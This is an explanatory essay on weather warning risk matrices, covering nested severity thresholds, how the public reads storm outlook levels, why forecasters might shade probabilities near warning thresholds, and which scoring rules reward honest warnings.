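In their worked example, the forecaster gives a 66% chance of more than 100 mm of rain, which is rated Yellow. The chances of more than 150 mm and more than 200 mm are both between 10% and 40%, which are rated Yellow and Orange respectively. The service therefore issues an Orange warning because of the smaller chance of extreme rain. Only a moderate 136 mm then falls, but the warning wasn't a mistake, because the forecaster never said that extreme rain was likely.

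Under the nested rules, the 9-9-9 forecast becomes a 27% chance of moderate rain or worse, an 18% chance of severe rain or worse and a 9% chance of extreme rain, which now produces a Yellow warning. The 11-0-0 forecast is still Yellow, so the more threatening forecast no longer gets the lower warning, but it doesn't get a higher one either. If each 9% rose to 10%, the chance of extreme rain would reach its threshold and the warning would be Orange.

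Taggart and Wilke call their system coherent because the warning level never falls when the chance of any nested category rises. To guarantee this, levels must not decrease up a column or from left to right along a row. The bottom row must also carry no warning, because there is always a small chance of severe weather.

### Choosing the thresholds

A coherent matrix can still have badly chosen thresholds. Taggart and Wilke suggest setting a separate threshold for each degree of severity by applying the cost-loss rule to the community's view of how bad misses and false alarms are.

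They illustrate this with a fictitious riverside town. A river height above 3 m floods a causeway, and residents consider a miss and a false alarm equally bad, so a Yellow warning requires a 50% chance. Above 4 m, the primary school has to close. A miss is then three times as bad as a false alarm, so an Orange warning requires a 25% chance. Above 6 m, water breaches a levee and isolates a third of the town. A miss is then four times as bad, so a Red warning requires a 20% chance.

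These thresholds make sense individually, but together they allow sudden jumps in the warning level. Suppose the chances of exceeding 3 m, 4 m and 6 m are 40%, 24% and 19%. All three are below their thresholds, so the town gets no warning. If the chance of exceeding 6 m rises to 20%, the warning goes straight to Red. Nesting ensures that the level moves in the right direction, but it doesn't limit how far a change of one percentage point can move it.

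The warning levels also don't rank expected losses. Suppose that severe rain would cost Sydney A$50 million and extreme rain A$100 million. A 39% chance of severe rain, with no chance of extreme rain, has an expected cost of A$19.5 million and gets a Yellow warning. A 10% chance of extreme rain, with only light rain otherwise, has an expected cost of A$10 million but gets a higher, Orange warning. Taggart and Wilke accept that multiplying likelihood by severity is inconsistent with their rules, and they see this as the essence of Cox's criticism of conventional matrices. They instead set thresholds according to whether each degree of severity is likely enough to justify the risk of a false alarm.

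They also allow the rules to change as an event approaches. They tested this on forecasts of heavy rain in Queensland from Tropical Cyclone Jasper on 17 December 2023. Two days ahead, the highest warning the rules allowed was Yellow. For the day itself, they used 51 simulations from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, each run from slightly different starting conditions. Rainfall in Cairns exceeded the extreme threshold of 415 mm in six of them, a probability of about 12%. A smoothed estimate gave 15%, and either figure was high enough for an Orange warning.

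The same centre's single high-resolution forecast predicted only 57 mm for Cairns, so it produced no warning. The city recorded 370 mm, which was severe but not extreme. The case shows why the method needs probabilities. A single forecast can only put the chance of each category at 0% or 100%, so under the rules for the day itself it could never have led to a Yellow warning. One storm can't show whether 12% or 15% was the right probability, though, and Taggart and Wilke chose the thresholds only for illustration.

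### The Met Office's matrix in practice

Compared with this system, the Met Office matrix that Taggart and Wilke examined has three weaknesses. Some cells in its bottom row are Yellow, its impact categories appear to be separate rather than nested, and the forecaster ticks only one cell. Taken literally, those Yellow cells would put the UK under a permanent warning. *Ensemble based first guess support towards a risk‐based severe weather warning service* (Neal, Boyle and colleagues, 2014) describes software that suggests warnings to Met Office forecasters. Taggart and Wilke point out that the paper defines the lowest likelihood band as anything below 20%, with no minimum above zero.

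They add that the Met Office's practice may be closer to their own system than the published matrix suggests. Forecasters issue a warning only when the likelihood of a hazard is above zero, so the UK is not under a permanent warning. The software has the same requirement, and its criteria refer to weather exceeding a given severity, which suggests that the categories are nested. The Met Office's impact tables support this reading, since they list lower-level impacts as also likely when severe weather is expected.

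The single tick is harder to defend, because the same forecast can justify two different levels. If the Sydney forecaster could tick only one cell, the 66% chance of more than 100 mm would give a Yellow and the chance of more than 200 mm would give an Orange. Taggart and Wilke warn that when the rules are loose, two forecasters with identical probabilities can issue different levels. The Flood Forecasting Centre narrows the choice by basing its statement on a "reasonable worst case", meaning the upper range of what could happen, but its guide doesn't give the probability at which that range starts.

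Loose rules also make warnings hard to verify against what happened. Citing a 2021 account, Taggart and Wilke report that the Met Office verifies its impact-based warnings to some extent subjectively, but not objectively. They add that a more objective attempt, published in 2024, ran into difficulties. Both axes of the matrix cause problems. The flood guide describes likelihood in words such as "possible" and "probable", without percentages. The Met Office's impact tables give only examples, and it says that some of the listed impacts may not occur and that some places in the warning area may escape them. A warning can also reduce the impacts it predicts, for instance if drivers stay at home.

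The software's suggestions are easier to check, at least for the weather itself. *Verification of area-based probabilistic first-guess severe weather warnings from MOGREPS* (Neal and Mylne, 2011) assessed an early version that covered 147 counties and unitary authorities. The warning service changed at the end of March 2011, and *Adapting the MOGREPS first-guess severe weather warning system to changing requirements* (Neal, Mylne and Robbins, 2011) describes the resulting changes to the software. Results for the software don't show whether forecasters chose the right colour, because the colour also depends on their judgement of the impacts.

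The Flood Forecasting Centre is trying to make the likelihood estimates in its matrix more objective and consistent. Lattimore and colleagues describe a trial last winter that fed sets of weather simulations into flood models, partly for this purpose. They expected preliminary results during 2026. Even if the trial succeeds, verifying the colours will still require a consistent record of which impacts occurred and where.

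## How do people read and use risk levels?

A risk level gives people less information than the probability forecast behind it, and how much that matters depends on the decision they face. Suppose a level covers probabilities of hail from 10% to 40%. The owner of a plant nursery can move the stock under cover for $2,500, and would lose $10,000 if hail hit it in the open. Under the cost-loss rule, the owner should move the stock if the probability exceeds 25%, but the level alone doesn't show whether it does.

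The owner hears the same risk level whether the forecast is 35% or 15%, but the better choice is different. At 35%, the expected loss from doing nothing is $3,500, which is $1,000 more than the cost of moving the stock. At 15%, the expected loss is only $1,500, so moving the stock costs $1,000 more than it saves on average.

The owner could use past records to find how often hail has followed that level, but this would give only an average. Suppose the forecasts at that level are calibrated and range evenly from 10% to 40%. Their average is 25%, so always moving the stock and never moving it both cost an average of $2,500 per occasion. If the owner knew the probability, they would pay $2,500 to move the stock on the half of occasions when it was above 25%. On the other half, they would leave the stock in place, with an average expected loss of $1,750. The overall average cost would be $2,125,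 which is $375 less per occasion than with the level alone.

When a forecast gives a risk level instead of an exact probability, the only people who lose useful information are those whose threshold for acting lies inside the level's range. Someone whose threshold is 5%, below the range, should act at every probability in it, and someone whose threshold is 60%, above the range, should act at none of them, so neither needs the exact figure. A wider range contains more people's thresholds, so more people lose information they could use.

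### Ranking the names

This calculation assumes that people know which probabilities a level covers. Many Americans don't know the order of the storm outlook's five levels. In a 2019 survey reported in *Colorful Language* (Ernst, Ripberger and colleagues, 2021), 3,006 US adults were asked to rank the levels' names from lowest risk to highest. The most common answer, given by 16.8%, was Slight, Marginal, Moderate, Enhanced, High. Only 6.8% gave the official order, which is Marginal, Slight, Enhanced, Moderate, High.

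Five words can be arranged in 120 different orders, so random guessing would produce the official order less than 1% of the time. People therefore have some sense of the scale, and over 60% put High at the top. Most mistakes are lower on the scale, where people swap Marginal with Slight and Enhanced with Moderate.

The survey offered no "don't know" option and showed the words in random order, so people who skipped the question left arbitrary answers in the data. These answers can't explain the whole result, because the 2021 review by Krocak and colleagues found that the same order was the most common in three independent national surveys and a Facebook survey. Skill with numbers helped only a little, as Ernst and colleagues estimate that the chance of giving the official order rose from 6% for the least numerate people to 16% for the most numerate.

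Interviews suggest why the names fail. In *An Examination of the SPC's Convective Outlook Products and Risk Category System* by Williams, Grundstein and So (2022), 30 members of the public sorted cards with the risk words on them. Only one put them in the official order, and 25 put Enhanced above Moderate. Many thought "Moderate" sounded like the middle of a scale. They had nothing to compare "Enhanced" with, and one complained that it "can mean anything". In a later survey, Williams and colleagues found that common risk words fall into three groups, for low, medium and high risk. If that is right, the center will struggle to find five words that people can reliably put in order.

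Colour helps at least some people rank the levels. When Williams and colleagues gave college students the colours along with the words, 67% improved their ranking and almost 40% reached the official order. Colour helped the interviewees less consistently, but their reactions to whole maps differed considerably from how they had sorted the cards. Most said they would start to worry at Moderate or High, and only a few at Enhanced. Some of them had seen the official order by then, so the map may not fully explain the difference. Someone who hears "Enhanced" on the radio gets neither the map nor an explanation of the order.

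### Replacing words with numbers

*Exploring the Differences in SPC Convective Outlook Interpretation* (Krocak, Ripberger and colleagues, 2022) reports a national survey of 3,000 US adults that tested alternatives to the names. Respondents were asked to imagine that at 8 a.m. on a Saturday they received a tornado forecast for that evening. Each saw one of 15 phrases, such as "a slight risk", "a level 2 of 5 risk" or "a 5% chance", then rated their concern from 0 to 100 and how likely they would be to change their plans. The phrases covered only the middle three levels, and the percentages were those that matched these levels at the time.

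Nobody saw two phrases, so nobody could work out the order by comparing them. The table gives the median concern.

| Phrase | Slight, level 2 or 5% | Enhanced, level 3 or 15% | Moderate, level 4 or 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 50 | just over 60 | 50 |
| Numbered level only | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Percentage only | 20 | 37.5 | 50 |
| Word and numbered level | 50 | 75 | 55 |
| Word and percentage | 20 | 50 | 45 |

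With words alone, people were as concerned about a Slight risk as about a Moderate one, which is two levels higher. When they saw numbered levels or percentages instead, their concern rose in the right order from Slight to Enhanced to Moderate. Adding the level number to the word did not produce this order, and it slightly widened the gap between Enhanced and Moderate. The answers about changing plans followed much the same pattern.

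Percentages produced much less concern than numbered levels. Median concern was 80 for "level 4 of 5" but only 50 for "a 30% chance", though both described the same forecast. Krocak and colleagues leave open whether it is better for concern to match the actual probability or for more people to respond.

The low figure for 30% is more striking because the survey question was about tornadoes "at your location", whereas the outlook's probabilities are for a tornado within 25 miles. A 30% chance of a tornado at one's own house would be extraordinary, and even within 25 miles, 30% is far above the normal chance anywhere in the country. People who don't know the normal chance may judge 30% as they would a 30% chance of rain, but they can see from "Level 4 of 5" that the forecast is near the top of the scale.

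About 200 people saw each phrase, which is enough to take the larger gaps seriously but not a difference as small as 45 versus 50. The survey also measured what people said they would do, not what they do on a stormy day, and it didn't include a map.

### Plans that depend on a level

Emergency managers know the levels much better than the public does. *Starting the Conversation* (Wanless, Stormer and colleagues, 2024) reports that 91% of emergency managers in one survey and 100% in a second used the outlook. These managers belonged to a panel that gives regular feedback on forecasts, so they may be keener users than most. Overall, they thought that replacing the words with numbered levels would help both the public and their own profession.

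Many managers wait for an Enhanced risk before they prepare. Cross, Cavanaugh and colleagues (2021) found this preference in a survey, reported in *The Impact of the Storm Prediction Center's Convective Outlooks and Watches*. They also report that managers tended to base their more valuable decisions on the Day 2 outlook, issued the day before. Krocak and colleagues write in their review that managers and broadcasters both use the outlook to decide how many staff to have on duty.

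A trigger like this is easy to write into a plan and avoids an argument on the day of the storm. It also makes the timing of the county's response depend on the center's conversion table. Between 2014 and early 2026, an Enhanced risk began at a 10% chance of a tornado but a 30% chance of severe wind. Under the cost-loss rule, a county that prepared at Enhanced was acting as if preparation could prevent a loss ten times its cost for tornadoes and about three times its cost for wind. The county didn't choose those ratios, though they may be reasonable, since tornadoes often do more harm.

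The same trigger can also suit some parts of the country badly. In some areas, forecasters have never issued a Moderate or High risk, or do so extremely rarely, so a plan that starts at Moderate might never start there. Broadcasters in these areas told researchers how hard it is to explain that a "Slight" day can be very significant locally.

The agency also finds the levels harder to change once plans depend on them. Ernst and colleagues report that in 2014 Craig Fugate, then head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, joined emergency managers in insisting that Moderate and High stay as they were. Krocak and colleagues suggest showing the public only numbers, but they warn that television stations, emergency managers and school districts have policies based on the current names. Some of those policies would probably need legally mandated revisions.

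### Near a boundary

People may also exaggerate the difference between two places on either side of a line. Forecasters worry about this, according to the WxEM Project, which runs the panel of emergency managers. Someone just outside the 30% contour sees the colour for 15% and may feel safe, although the forecast there could be close to 30%. The project asked its panel about replacing the lines with continuous probabilities, which would change gradually across the map.

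Williams and colleagues showed interviewees a map with Tuscaloosa, Alabama, on the line between Slight and Enhanced. The most common reaction was to ask which way the storm was moving, though the outlook covers the whole day and doesn't show movement. Some prepared for the higher level, while others hoped for the lower one. Several thought that being on the edge made severe weather less likely or the forecast less certain. Others correctly placed themselves at the low end of Enhanced, and one person averaged the two levels and expected "a 3.5".

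Tornado warnings offer a clearer test because each warning is a polygon on a map, and a house is either inside or outside it. If people took the edge literally, their estimate of the chance of a tornado would drop to nearly zero just outside it. Sherman-Morris, Vaughn and Senkbeil (2022) summarise research that found a smaller drop. They also cite Nagele and Trainor's study of real warnings, which found no relationship between being inside the polygon and taking protective action.

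People seem to think risk changes gradually across the edge of a warning area rather than suddenly at the line. They could still be exaggerating the change, since the real difference in risk between two neighbouring houses may be tiny. We also can't tell from the warning studies how people read a map with five colours.

On such a map, people judge their own level partly by the other levels shown. Most of Williams and colleagues' interviewees were less worried about their own location when the map had no High area. Others were less worried when there was a High area elsewhere, because it made Enhanced look minor by comparison.

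### False alarms and later warnings

Any agency that warns at low probabilities will issue many false alarms, even with perfectly calibrated forecasts. If forecasts range evenly from 10% to 40%, the event does not happen three times out of four. With a higher threshold, the agency issues fewer false alarms but misses more events. In Wilks's hypothetical forecasts, raising the warning threshold from 30% to 50% would cut the false alarm ratio from about 41% to 29%, but it would also cut the probability of detection from 88% to about 71%.

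Whether that trade is worthwhile depends partly on whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to the next warning. The simple cost-loss model leaves out this "cry wolf" effect. If the effect is real, the best threshold is higher than C/L, because each false alarm also weakens the response to later warnings. If it isn't, an agency that raises its threshold to protect its credibility misses more events without improving the response to its warnings.

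Ernst and colleagues suggest that the names of the levels could make the problem worse. Someone who thinks Enhanced is the second-highest level may expect more than forecasters meant, and lose trust when little happens. This is plausible, but the researchers had people rank words and did not study how they behaved after a false alarm.

It is also hard to know which false alarms people have experienced. *Thinking Outside the Polygon* describes how researchers asked Oklahomans, after two storm events, whether they had been under a tornado warning, and then compared their locations with the official warning polygons. Some people outside the polygons believed they had been under a warning. This was more common among people who were close to a tornado warning or inside another kind of warning, such as one for a severe thunderstorm.

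For these people, a warning that was correct for the next town can feel like a false alarm. A town's official false alarm ratio may therefore poorly reflect what its residents remember, and a study that finds no link between that ratio and people's behaviour could be missing a real effect. If researchers instead ask people how many false alarms they recall, the count will include some warnings that never applied to them.

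### Publishing the probability beside the level

Printing the probability next to the level would solve the nursery owner's problem and let a county set its own trigger. It might also soften the reaction to false alarms, since a 30% forecast makes clear that the event may not happen. In their review, Krocak and colleagues find considerable evidence that including probabilities improves decisions, although the benefit depends on how the probabilities are presented. They recommend using percentages, with a clear statement of what each percentage refers to, and warn against phrases such as "1 in 20".

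*The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports two experiments that compared a plain warning polygon with five formats showing probabilities. With probabilities, people better understood how likely a tornado was and trusted the warning more. The formats that used colour also caused several misunderstandings.

But many people may not look at the probability. Bill Bunting of the Storm Prediction Center told Harding (2021), in *Aware 2021*, that many people read the risk terms in the old three-level outlook and ignored the probabilities. The center responded by adding two levels, so that almost any change in the probabilities would also change the level. This narrowed the range of probabilities each level covers, but the names of the two new levels are the ones people find hardest to rank.

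Percentages also help some people more than others. When Krocak and colleagues' survey showed words and percentages together, highly numerate people gave the three risks median concern ratings of 10, 19 and 28. Less numerate people gave median ratings of 19, 50 and 50, so even with the percentages, their median concern was no higher for Moderate than for Enhanced.

A more serious objection is that probabilities can discourage people from acting when they should. In the tornado experiments, when the polygon's edge marked a 10% chance, people who saw probabilities made fewer correct sheltering decisions when the probability was low. People may also respond in proportion to the probability, which psychologists call probability matching. Someone who does this shelters about 30% of the time when the chance is 30%, whereas someone following the cost-loss rule would shelter every time or never.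 Miran, Ling and Rothfusz found that urgency strengthened this effect in a hypothetical tornado, but still concluded that warnings with likelihoods led to more conscious decisions and greater safety.

In the survey, a 5% chance produced a median concern of 20, compared with 50 for "a slight risk". The lower figure may well be more sensible for someone deciding whether to cancel a picnic. But sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes and can save a life, so the threshold for doing it should be far below 10%, and ignoring a 10% chance is a dangerous error. The case for showing probabilities is therefore stronger for an outlook issued hours or days ahead than for a warning that needs an immediate response.

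A promising format for the outlook is a numbered level with a percentage, such as "level 3 of 5 (15% chance)". Using it would remove the confusing names, show people where the forecast falls on the scale, and still give the nursery owner the percentage needed for the decision. The experiment by Krocak and colleagues tested words with numbered levels and words with percentages, but not this combination.

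## Why would a forecaster shade a forecast near a threshold?

When an emergency plan starts at a particular risk level, a forecaster whose estimate is just below that level's threshold can trigger the plan by adding a few percentage points. The Brier score does little to discourage this because it barely penalizes such small changes.

### A small model

As an illustration, suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports some probability to the agency. The directive assigns the higher of two levels if the reported probability is at least t. The agency grades the forecaster by the Brier score, but the forecaster also gains a benefit B, in the same units as the score, if the higher level is issued.

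When p is below t, the cheapest way to get the higher level is to report exactly t. This adds (t − p)² to the expected penalty, so shading pays when

(t − p)² < B, that is, when t − p < √B.

If the threshold is 30% and the benefit B is 0.0025, √B is 0.05, so the forecaster shades the forecast whenever their belief is above 25% but below 30%.

| Real belief | Extra penalty for reporting 30% | Benefit minus penalty | Best report |
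|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0.0036 | −0.0011 | 24% |
| 25% | 0.0025 | 0 | 25% or 30% |
| 26% | 0.0016 | +0.0009 | 30% |
| 28% | 0.0004 | +0.0021 | 30% |

A benefit of 0.0025 is very small, since a forecaster who honestly reports a 30% probability already expects a penalty of 0.21, about 84 times as much. Cutting the benefit to a quarter only halves the width of the zone.

When forecasts are reported in coarser steps, shading is worthwhile for a narrower range of beliefs. Hurricane forecasters use steps of ten points, and "high" starts at 70%. A forecaster who believes the probability is 64% would honestly round to 60%. Rounding to 70% instead adds 0.0020 to the expected penalty. With the same benefit of 0.0025, shading is worthwhile only for beliefs between 63.75% and 65%, a range of just over one point.

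### What shading would leave in the records

Suppose the forecaster's private beliefs are calibrated whole percentages, and each one from 20% to 40% comes up 100 times. An honest record would contain 100 reports of each number. If the forecaster shades beliefs of 26% to 29% up to 30%, the record contains 500 reports of 30% and none from 26% to 29%. The event follows only 28% of the reports of 30%, because 28% is the average of the five beliefs behind them.

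The cluster of reports at 30% is much easier to notice than the shortfall in events. Across 500 forecasts, chance alone typically moves the observed frequency by about two points, so an observed frequency of 28% would look normal. An investigator would need about 2,000 such forecasts for the two-point shortfall to be twice the typical chance error.

But a cluster of forecasts at 30% isn't proof of shading either, since people like round numbers. A better test is to compare the number of forecasts at 30% with the number at a round value that isn't a threshold, or to compare the number at 30% before and after the agency moves the threshold. A careful forecaster could also make shading harder to detect by reporting 31%. If the forecaster's true belief is 27%, this worsens the expected score by 0.0016, which is still less than the benefit.

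If the sign of B is reversed, the forecaster loses 0.0025 when the higher level is issued. A forecaster who believes anything from 30% to 33% will then report 29% to stay below the threshold. Reports now cluster just below the threshold and understate the risk, since the event follows 31% of the reports of 29%.

If half of an office's forecasters shade up and half shade down, the event follows 31% of the reports of 29% and 28% of the reports of 30%, so it follows the lower forecast more often than the higher one. The errors cancel when the two numbers are combined, so a calibration check that groups all forecasts between 25% and 35% would not detect them.

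The model assumes that the forecaster has one exact belief, but real judgement is vaguer. Someone torn between 27% and 31% can choose 31% without feeling dishonest. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) points out that proper scores formally guarantee honesty only when the forecaster knows the true distribution, which is rare.

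### Where the benefit comes from

The most obvious reason to shade a forecast is to avoid blame for a missed event. An earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy killed 309 people in 2009, and prosecutors tried a group of seismologists for failing to warn the public. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) recounts that a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter in 2012 and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld the official's sentence, by then reduced to two years. Few forecasters will face a trial, but a much smaller threat could create a benefit of 0.0025.

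False alarms give forecasters a reason to shade the other way. Shops lose a day's trade and officials have to explain why they closed the schools, so a forecaster who expects complaints may prefer to stay below the threshold. People who pay for the response may also want a lower forecast, and can tell the forecaster so before it goes out. But what they want depends on who pays, since a local government might welcome a higher level that released national money.

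A forecaster who is reluctant to change yesterday's level can shade the forecast up or down. In the model, a forecaster who gains 0.0025 by leaving the level alone would keep the higher level when they believe the probability is 26%, and the lower level when they believe it is 33%. The published level then changes late, both when the danger is rising and when it is falling. Some users may prefer this stability, because starting and stopping preparations is expensive. An agency could meet that preference openly by setting separate thresholds in the directive for raising and lowering a level.

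Blame for misses and blame for false alarms can be combined into a single B. Let M be the blame for having issued the lower level when the event happens, and F the blame for having issued the higher level when it doesn't. The expected benefit of the higher level is then

B = pM − (1 − p)F.

This is positive when p is greater than F/(M + F), which is effectively the forecaster's personal threshold. Someone who expects nine times as much blame for a miss as for a false alarm would like to warn at any probability above 10%. If the official threshold is 30%, that person has a reason to shade upwards. The incentive disappears only if M is 7/3 times F, because the personal threshold is then also 30%. In this model, therefore, forecasters have a reason to shade when the relative blame they expect for misses and false alarms differs from the relative weight the agency gave them.

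### The forecaster's dilemma

The public mostly discusses forecasts after a disaster. Lerch and colleagues cite headlines about the financial crisis, Hurricane Sandy and the L'Aquila trial as examples. They argue that judging forecasts only then rewards people who always predict disaster, and they call this the forecaster's dilemma.

They demonstrate this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, which we can think of as storm strengths relative to the average. Part of each outcome is predictable, and the rest is chance, which accounts for two-thirds of the variance. A "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts it. An "extremist" knows it too but always adds 2.5, which is two and a half times the standard deviation of the outcomes. A third forecaster knows nothing about the individual case and always forecasts the average. The table shows their mean squared errors, where lower is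 better.

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always forecasts the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all outcomes, the extremist is by far the worst. Among the most extreme 5%, the extremist appears to be the best.

This happens because extreme outcomes are usually partly bad luck. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages only about 0.67, because nobody could have foreseen the rest. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is slightly closer to 2. An inquiry that looked only at these cases would conclude that the perfect forecaster had underestimated the danger and that the extremist had foreseen it.

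The same problem is starker with a yes-or-no event. On days when the event happens, the Brier penalty is 0.49 for an honest 30% and zero for 100%. The incentive remains when reviewers count the quiet days but give them less weight. If they count days with an event three times as heavily as the others, a forecaster who believes 30% gets the best expected score by reporting about 56%.

The dilemma depends on the outcome being hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the predictable part of the outcome large enough, the perfect forecaster scored best even on the extreme cases. The problem is therefore much more likely to affect forecasts of tomorrow's tornadoes than forecasts of tomorrow's tides.

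Evaluators can avoid this problem by checking calibration, which groups cases by forecast rather than by outcome. Lerch and colleagues also tested scores that emphasise extreme values but still use every case. Under one of these scores, the perfect forecaster's penalty was 0.018 and the extremist's was 0.575. A target based only on the probability of detection lacks this protection because it ignores every case in which the event did not occur.

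Weather agencies can follow this advice for common events, but it is harder to follow after a disaster. An inquiry follows a single event, and its members may have no comparable forecasts to examine. Forecasters who expect to face such an inquiry have a reason to overstate the risk, whether or not the forecast is near a threshold.

### When the audience expects exaggeration

So far we have assumed that nobody reacts to the shading. If emergency managers learned that a forecaster's 30% often meant 27%, they would discount it, and the forecaster would have to exaggerate more to get the same response. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out where this process can settle. In their model, an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both, and both know that they prefer somewhat different actions. The sender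 ends up revealing only which of several intervals the true value lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such outcomes exist, but supplied a correct one.

*Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides (Wolitzky, 2024), presents a simple case in which the true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants the action to match the true value, and the sender wants it to be higher by b. Messages are free, and each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it.

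Suppose the value is the chance of a flood, and the forecaster wants the county to prepare as though that chance were ten points higher than it really is. The formula then allows at most two messages, "below 30%" and "above 30%". The county treats the lower message as 15% and the higher one as 65%, the averages of the two ranges. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% wants the county to act as though it were 30%. The lower message is 15 points away from that and the higher one is 35, so the forecaster truthfully sends the lower message.

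Coarse messages work here because the smallest exaggeration they allow is too large to be worthwhile, whereas the forecaster could always add ten points to an exact number. If the forecaster and the county differ by five points, the forecaster can credibly report which of three intervals the probability is in, with boundaries at about 13% and 47%. If they differ by 25 points or more, the county learns nothing from any message.

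This reason for publishing levels has nothing to do with simplicity, but it only partly applies to a public agency. In the model, the sender faces no direct penalty for any message, and the receiver knows exactly how the sender's preferences differ. A weather agency publishes forecasts every day, and anyone can compare them with the weather, so regular exaggeration eventually worsens its scores. Most of the public also doesn't know which way a forecaster might lean. And the storm outlook's levels come from a written table, which the center revised partly because emergency managers asked for finer distinctions. The model is more relevant to a private briefing about a very rare event, for which there is no useful record.

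Other economists have studied senders who face a penalty for misreporting. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* is closer to the shading model, where the Brier score penalises misreporting. According to Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, that paper finds that such penalties can make communication more informative than it is without them. In Bertomeu's own model, the sender has a private reference point, such as the output of an internal computer model, and incurs a penalty for reporting something different.

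Bertomeu also finds that when the two sides' interests differ moderately, a label with a number does better than either alone. When their interests are very close, both sides prefer the label alone. These findings don't apply directly to a hurricane outlook, because Bertomeu's sender chooses the label freely, while the hurricane center derives "low" or "high" from the percentage.

### Forecasters who want to look well informed

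A forecaster may also misreport without caring what anyone does with the forecast. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, study an expert whose only aim is to seem well informed. An evaluator hears the forecast, sees what happens and revises their opinion of the expert's ability, but this usually doesn't encourage honesty.

Their simplest example has two possible outcomes and an expert who receives a private signal pointing to one of them. If signals are right 80% of the time on average, the expert will report them truthfully only when the event's prior probability is between 20% and 80%. If a flood has a prior probability of 5%, a signal that points to a flood raises the probability to about 17%, so a flood is still unlikely. An expert who wants to seem accurate will therefore pretend that the signal pointed to no flood. Saying "17%" would not help, because the evaluator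 could infer that the expert had received the flood signal, which will probably turn out to be wrong.

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), a second paper from the same year, considers forecasts of a quantity. If average rainfall for a season is 100 mm, the forecaster's private information points to 140 mm, and the two deserve equal weight, the honest forecast is 120 mm. But if the audience expects honesty, the forecaster looks best by acting as though the private information had pointed to 120 mm, and so forecasts 110 mm. Once the audience understands this temptation, forecasts stop leaning towards the average but become less precise. In a related model in *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen), the expert sends at most two different messages, which convey the direction of the private information but not its strength.

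Other incentives lead forecasters to exaggerate. In a contest where only the best forecaster wins, an unusual forecast is attractive because few rivals will share the prize if it is right. Ottaviani and Sørensen also find that experts who know their own ability may exaggerate when the audience expects an honest statement of belief, because better experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) brings reputation, contests and bias into a single framework.

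These models were built to describe financial analysts and other professional advisers. The 2006 forecasting model explicitly assumes that forecasters don't care about the decisions people make with their forecasts, which is a poor description of someone issuing flood warnings. A national weather service can also judge its staff on thousands of past forecasts, so one more has little effect on anyone's reputation. The models fit rare disasters better, because a single forecast can define a career. Even then, forecasters could shade in either direction. An expert may understate the risk of a rare flood if judged on every occasion, but overstate it if judged only after floods.

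### Hedging and caution

A low threshold can look like exaggeration to people who experience the false alarms. Suppose a town considers a missed flood nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the directive requires a warning whenever the chance of a flood is at least 10%. A forecaster who believes the chance is 12% and issues the warning is reporting an honest probability and applying the caution the town asked for, rather than hedging, even though 88% of such warnings will be followed by no flood.

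A forecaster who believes the probability is 7% but reports 10% "to be safe" is hedging, even if the motive is good. The directive's 10% threshold already accounts for the greater harm of a miss, so this forecaster is counting it twice. If forecasters routinely add five points, the town's effective threshold falls from 10% to 5%, as though a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio nobody in the town chose.

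Wilson and Ebert distinguish the forecaster's judgement from the decision rule that turns it into a yes-or-no forecast, and caution about misses belongs in the rule. The Flood Forecasting Centre's "reasonable worst case" is a borderline example, because it puts the caution into the estimate but the centre tells users so. A forecaster who privately rounds up gives users no such notice, and misleads those who ignore the risk level and use the percentage with their own costs and losses. If the town wants warnings at 5%, the agency can write 5% into the directive, and a forecaster who believes the probability is 7% can then issue the warning and still report 7%.

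## Which scoring rules reward the honest level?

A town's directive can set a 5% threshold for warnings, but the agency also scores the forecasters on their warnings. If a different threshold would give a better expected score, forecasters must choose between following the directive and scoring well. With a consistent scoring function, following the directive gives the best expected score. Taggart and colleagues show that several popular measures of warnings are not consistent.

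### Measures that move the threshold

Agencies often report the probability of detection together with the false alarm ratio. A forecaster who always warns gets a perfect probability of detection, and one who never warns has no false alarms, so neither measure works as a goal by itself. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology therefore sets annual targets for both. Its fire weather warnings in each region should have a probability of detection of at least 0.7 and a false alarm ratio of at most 0.4. Taggart and colleagues calculate that, for idealised calibrated forecasts, warning whenever the chance is about 30% or more is a reasonable way to start the year, but the best strategy after that depends on how the year has gone.

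Suppose that, late in the year, a region has had 18 days of dangerous fire weather and forecasters warned of 16 of them. They also gave 14 false alarms. Their probability of detection is 0.89, well above the target, but their false alarm ratio is 14/30, or 0.47, which is too high. Five more correct warnings and no more false alarms would lower the ratio to 0.40. With those five, they could miss seven more dangerous days and still finish with a probability of detection of 0.70. To meet both targets, they should now warn only when they are almost certain, although the fires are as dangerous as they were at the start of the year.

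The Critical Success Index, which dates from 1884, divides the number of hits (events that forecasters warned of) by the total number of hits, misses and false alarms. It leaves out quiet days with no warning, which would otherwise swamp the record of a rare event. Suppose the record so far contains h hits, m misses and f false alarms, and n is their total. If the next event has probability p, the expected index after one more case is

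(h + p)/(n + 1) with a warning, and

ph/(n + 1) + (1 − p)h/n without one.

The warning gives the higher value when p > h/(2h + m + f), where h, m and f are the forecaster's hits, misses and false alarms so far. A forecaster with 40 hits, 20 misses and 40 false alarms should therefore warn above 29%. One with a worse record of 10 hits, 30 misses and 60 false alarms should warn above 9%. The threshold is highest for a perfect record, at 50%.

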